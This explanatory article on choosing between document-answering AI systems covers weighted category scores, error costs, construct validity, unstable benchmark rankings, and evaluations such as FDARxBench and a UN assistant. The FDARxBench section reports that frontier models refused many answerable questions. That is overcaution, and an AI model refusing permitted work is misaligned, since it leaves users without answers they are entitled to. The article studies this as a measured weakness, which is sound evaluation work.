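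If 90% of customers' questions are lookups and the other two types make up 5% each, A leads by 91.0% to 87.2%. If half are lookups and the other two types a quarter each, B leads by 84.0% to 75.0%.

The company can also calculate how common lookups must be for A to score higher overall. A is 7 points better on lookups, while B is 15 points better on multi-hop questions and 35 points better on unanswerable ones. If the last two types are equally common, A scores higher overall when lookups make up more than about 78% of the questions. If all the other questions are unanswerable, lookups must make up more than 83%. A rough estimate of the share of lookups is enough if it is well above or below both thresholds.

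So far, every error has counted the same. If w is a type's share of the questions, e is the system's error rate on it and c is the cost of an error, the expected cost per question is the sum of w × e × c over all the types. Here are the errors in 1,000 questions with the first mix:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed lookups, out of 900 | 45 | 108 |
| Failed multi-hop questions, out of 50 | 20 | 12.5 |
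| Invented answers to unanswerable questions, out of 50 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Total cost if every error costs 1 | 90 | 128 |
| Total cost if an invented answer costs 5 | 190 | 158 |

Model B is the better choice if an invented answer does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as another error, even though only one question in 20 is unanswerable.

The company also needs the shares of wrong answers and refusals for each question type, because some failures are worse than others. Suppose A's failed lookups are all wrong figures, while B's are all refusals, which send the customer to staff. If a refusal is weighted 1 and any wrong answer 5, A's errors total 450 and B's total 208.

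Errors in the same category also vary in how much harm they do. A wrong office address and a wrong instruction about contaminated water are both failed lookups. The company could put safety questions in their own category, or have someone grade how serious each error is.

### What a category score is evidence of

B's score of 75% on multi-hop questions is a reliable estimate of its accuracy on customers' two-document questions only if B earned the score by combining facts and the customers' questions and documents are like those in the test. B may have used shortcuts to answer some of the test questions, and it may be less accurate on unfamiliar documents.

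Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the ability its makers wanted to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half came with evidence of construct validity. These proportions are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

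The review also found that 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, choosing test items because they are easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a model's score on questions from Wikipedia may not predict how well it answers questions about a company's scanned tables and staff notices.

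*CRAG* avoids some of these problems because its questions draw on the kinds people ask smart assistants. But many test results lack this justification. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the model's capabilities.

Different category names don't guarantee that the scores measure different abilities. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many independent patterns there are in a set of results. They break the differences between models into separate patterns and calculate the effective dimensionality,

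ED = 1 / Σλ²,

where λ is the share of the variation that each pattern explains. If one pattern explains everything, ED is 1. If one explains 90% and another 10%, it is about 1.2. Sha and Zhao treat the figure as a rough upper limit, because right-or-wrong scores tend to inflate it.

The 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, have an ED of only 1.1, so a model that does well in one subject nearly always does well in the others. A test of whether models call software functions correctly has 20 categories, which reduce to about seven groups. Scores on eight question types could likewise contain far fewer than eight separate findings, and averaging them would then count a shared skill several times.

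Categories whose scores rise and fall together across all models may still rank the few that a company is considering differently. Across 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and one that tests reasoning about stories. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both. A company comparing models of similar size could therefore face a trade-off that doesn't appear in the full results.

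### Why overall rankings are unstable

Sha and Zhao also tried random weightings of the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Of these weightings, 38% changed which model ranked first. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

Rankings can also differ by topic. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The correlation between topic rankings and the overall ranking ranged from 0.60 to more than 0.93. It was lowest for data processing and analysis, where three Claude models were in the top five although none was in the top 20 overall. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI, so the overall ranking partly reflects what developers ask.

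These votes date from mid-2025 and record preferences, not whether an answer matched a document. When only one answer to a mathematics problem was correct, people chose it 74% of the time. Smaller topics also have noisier rankings, which accounts for some of the disagreement. But Jung and colleagues' remedy, a tool that lets users choose and weight the topics themselves, would suit document tests too.

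The ranking by average score can change even when the order of the models within each category stays the same. Zhang and Hardt (2024) showed this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by adding random labels to some tasks. If only lookups and multi-hop questions count, with equal weights, the water company's system B leads system A by 81.5% to 77.5%. If 60% of the multi-hop reference answers are wrong, and neither system matches any of them, the multi-hop scores fall to 24% for A and 30% for B. B is still better on multi-hop questions, but the errors have shrunk its lead there, so A now leads overall by 59.5% to 59.0%.

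Ranking the models within each category and then combining the ranks doesn't solve the problem. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, two of three models tie for first place across nine tasks. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, even though the original three stay in the same order on every task. Across 18 existing benchmarks, they found that the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. So when a test has very different question types, its category scores are informative but their average is fragile.

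Adding questions reduces random error, but it doesn't determine how to weight the categories. *Position* (2026) adds that new tasks often share data sources, design choices or scoring methods with the old ones, so they provide less new evidence than the same number of independent tasks would.

### What category scores leave out

A model's score also depends on the software around it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the language model's effect from the software's in leaderboards for AI agents. Its corrected ranking, which removes the software's effect, is useful for comparing models in general. But a company needs the score of the particular combination of model and software it will run, including its search, prompt and response time.

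Most document tests ask isolated questions, and *CRAG* leaves conversations to future work. Customers, however, ask follow-up questions such as "And the year before?", and the system has to work out what they mean before it can search. An early mistake can also carry over into later answers. A system with excellent scores on isolated questions could therefore do poorly in conversation.

Scores also go out of date. A supplier may update the model, or the company may add thousands of documents that make the right passage harder to find. Public tests become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected results on 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Models had reached at least 80% on 27 of them, including most of the reading comprehension tests. If every candidate scores 97% or 98% on lookups,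 those scores can confirm that all are adequate but can't help much in choosing between them.

### What profiles do well

A profile is more useful for ruling systems out than for ranking them. If the company needs a system to decline at least 80% of unanswerable questions, A's score of 50% disqualifies it regardless of the mix of questions. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 30-point shortfall.

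The company can also use a model's profile to decide what to fix. A stricter prompt might raise A's low score on unanswerable questions, while a second search step might be needed to raise its low multi-hop score. The company can then check whether the fix worked and whether it lowered the score in another category.

Other people can use a profile of category scores more easily than an average because they can apply their own weights to it. Yang and colleagues report that the mix of subjects differed greatly between uses, but the mix of question types was similar. If that holds elsewhere, a company with no traffic of its own could use the mix of question types from a similar service.

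That observation comes from Meta researchers who work on assistants for the general public, so it may not extend to lawyers searching contracts or engineers reading manuals. Scores could also differ even if the mix of questions were similar, since a system that correctly answers 95% of lookups about films might get far fewer right about loan agreements.

### Tests built for a particular job

Testing with the documents that people will use removes some of this uncertainty. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff who assess generic drugs. The researchers generated more than 17,000 questions from 700 drug labels, which are long documents covering doses, risks and trial results. FDA experts reviewed 50 initial questions, and the researchers turned their comments into criteria that a language model applied to the rest.

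Factual questions draw on one section of a label, and multi-hop questions on two. To create an unanswerable question, a program inserted a medical term that appears nowhere in the label. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Model | Factual, full label | Multi-hop, full label | Refusal F1 | Factual, gold passages | Multi-hop, gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 56% | 43% | 0.73 | 79% | 73% |
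| Qwen 32B | 53% | 47% | 0.76 | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 42% | 0.70 | 82% | 81% |
| Llama 8B | 50% | 26% | 0.80 | 78% | 67% |

With the full label, Claude Opus came first on facts, Qwen 32B on multi-hop questions and Llama 8B on refusals, so anyone choosing among them has to decide which of these question types matters most.

The refusal score is an F1 score that gives equal weight to the share of unanswerable questions a model declined and the share of its refusals that were justified. Xiong and colleagues report that frontier models declined about 99% of the unanswerable questions but also refused too many others. If GPT-5.2 declined that many, its score of 0.70 implies that nearly half of its refusals were of answerable questions. A drug assessor might accept that in exchange for almost no invented answers, so the agency may not want to weight the two shares equally.

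All the models did much better with the gold passages than with the full label, which suggests that finding the evidence was the main difficulty. But the ten models' factual scores with the full label were unusually close, between 50% and 56%, although the models differed greatly in size. The questions themselves may have limited the scores, because drug labels repeat and qualify the same facts in several places, and a question written from one section may have a different good answer elsewhere. Unnecessary refusals may also have lowered accuracy.

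Even this test covers only part of the assessors' job. Assessors compare a proposed generic drug with an approved one, but each test question concerns a single label. Xiong and colleagues note that more realistic questions, such as how food affects a drug's absorption, safety and dose, may require information from more than two sections.

Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, built a test for RAND, a US research institute. Systems sorted claims about research reports into six categories of truthfulness, which allowed for partial inaccuracies, unsupported assertions and conflicting opinions, with accuracy between 48% and 54%. Random guessing would score about 17% if the six categories were equally common, so these results are much better than 50% on a yes/no test, which guessing alone would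 achieve.

The overall figure still doesn't show how useful the systems would be. Accepting a false claim is usually worse than confusing "partly inaccurate" with "unsupported", so a policy team would need to know which categories the systems mixed up. Abdurahaman and colleagues conclude that the systems might need changes and stress-testing before they can reliably support high-stakes work. The test doesn't yet include claims that draw on several reports, so it can't support a decision about using these systems for literature reviews.

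### An evaluation that led to repairs

Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, evaluated a document assistant at the United Nations International Computing Centre before its public release. The assistant uses Apertus, an open Swiss language model, to answer questions about World Bank documents. The team built most of its questions from that collection:

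- For single-fact questions, a language model wrote about 1,000 candidates from 200 documents. Filters kept the 189 that had a stated answer, made sense without the document and asked for only one fact.
- For multi-hop questions, a program linked related passages and generated questions from them. The filters kept 136 of 414. The program also produced some single-hop questions, so this category may be mixed.
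- For unanswerable questions, a model altered facts from the documents and asked about the altered versions. The team then searched the whole collection with three embedding models and kept a question only if all three checks found no answer. This left 496 questions.
- For false-premise questions, a model changed one detail of a stated fact and placed it in a question beginning "Given that...". This produced 110 questions.

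The team ran GPT-5 with the same search for comparison. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Question type | Successful response | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact | Correct answer | 69% (62–75) | 85% (79–89) |
| Multi-hop | Correct answer | 58% (50–66) | 86% (79–91) |
| Unanswerable | Refusal | 23% (19–26) | 72% (68–76) |
| False premise | Correction | 7% (4–14) | 18% (12–26) |

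GPT-5 did better than Apertus in every category, so it would do better on any mix of these questions. But Dandapani and colleagues did not recommend replacing Apertus, which the computing centre had chosen because it wanted an open model for transparency and control over its own system. They describe GPT-5 as a reference point, "not a normative target", and used the scores to decide what to repair first.

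For unanswerable questions, they recommend that the assistant check whether the search found strong enough evidence and decline to answer if it did not. They consider invented answers especially serious because these often cite real documents. They also recommend preserving the assistant's low refusal rate on answerable questions, of which it refused fewer than 5%.

They set priorities by the size of the gap between the two systems. This can understate a problem that both have. The gap on false premises was only 11 points, but Apertus corrected just 7% of them.

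Checking the question against the retrieved evidence, as proposed for false premises, may not be enough. When the premise was true, GPT-5 answered 67% of the questions correctly without any documents but only 22% with the search. The search may therefore often have returned unhelpful passages, which would leave little useful evidence to check the question against. Rerunning these questions with the gold evidence would show whether to fix the search first.

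### Steps for making the choice

1. **Estimate the question mix.** Have two people label a few hundred real questions by type. In a sample of 300, a type that makes up 5% of the questions has a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. Logs can mislead, because users stop asking questions that the old system answered badly. Without a log, try several plausible mixes and see whether the same system wins each time.

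2. **Set minimum scores before seeing any results.** Derive them from the number of errors that the company can tolerate. If 50 in every 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the company can accept ten invented answers, the system must decline at least 80% of them. Set a limit on refusals of answerable questions too. If no system meets the minimums, the company can have staff check the answers or restrict the system to the question types it handles well.

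3. **Test complete systems on the company's own documents.** Use the search, prompt and settings that customers will get, and include some conversations. Generated questions may not rank good systems correctly, so have people who have not seen the passages write some of them. After launch, grade a sample of real answers by type. If they are much worse than the test scores, the test is a poor guide to real use.

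4. **Report ranges, including one for the weighted score.** If a category has weight w, accuracy p and n questions, the margin for the weighted score is 1.96 × √(Σw²p(1 − p)/n). With 100 questions per category and a mix that is 90% lookups, A's lead of 3.8 points has a margin of about 7 points if the two systems' results are treated as unrelated samples. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the lookups, and using 500 of them would reduce it to about 3 points. Minimum scores need ranges as well. B's 85% on 100 unanswerable questions could mean a true rate of 78%, but the same score on 200 questions would put the lower end at about 80%. If two systems pass every minimum and neither is clearly better, choose by price, speed or ease of maintenance.

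5. **Retest after every change.** Dandapani and colleagues keep a fixed set of questions for this and warn that their results apply only to the configurations they tested. A new model version, prompt, search method or large batch of documents should each trigger a retest. Keep the questions private so that developers cannot tune the system to them, and add new ones as customers' questions change. Compare the results by category, since a new version that raises the average may also invent more answers.
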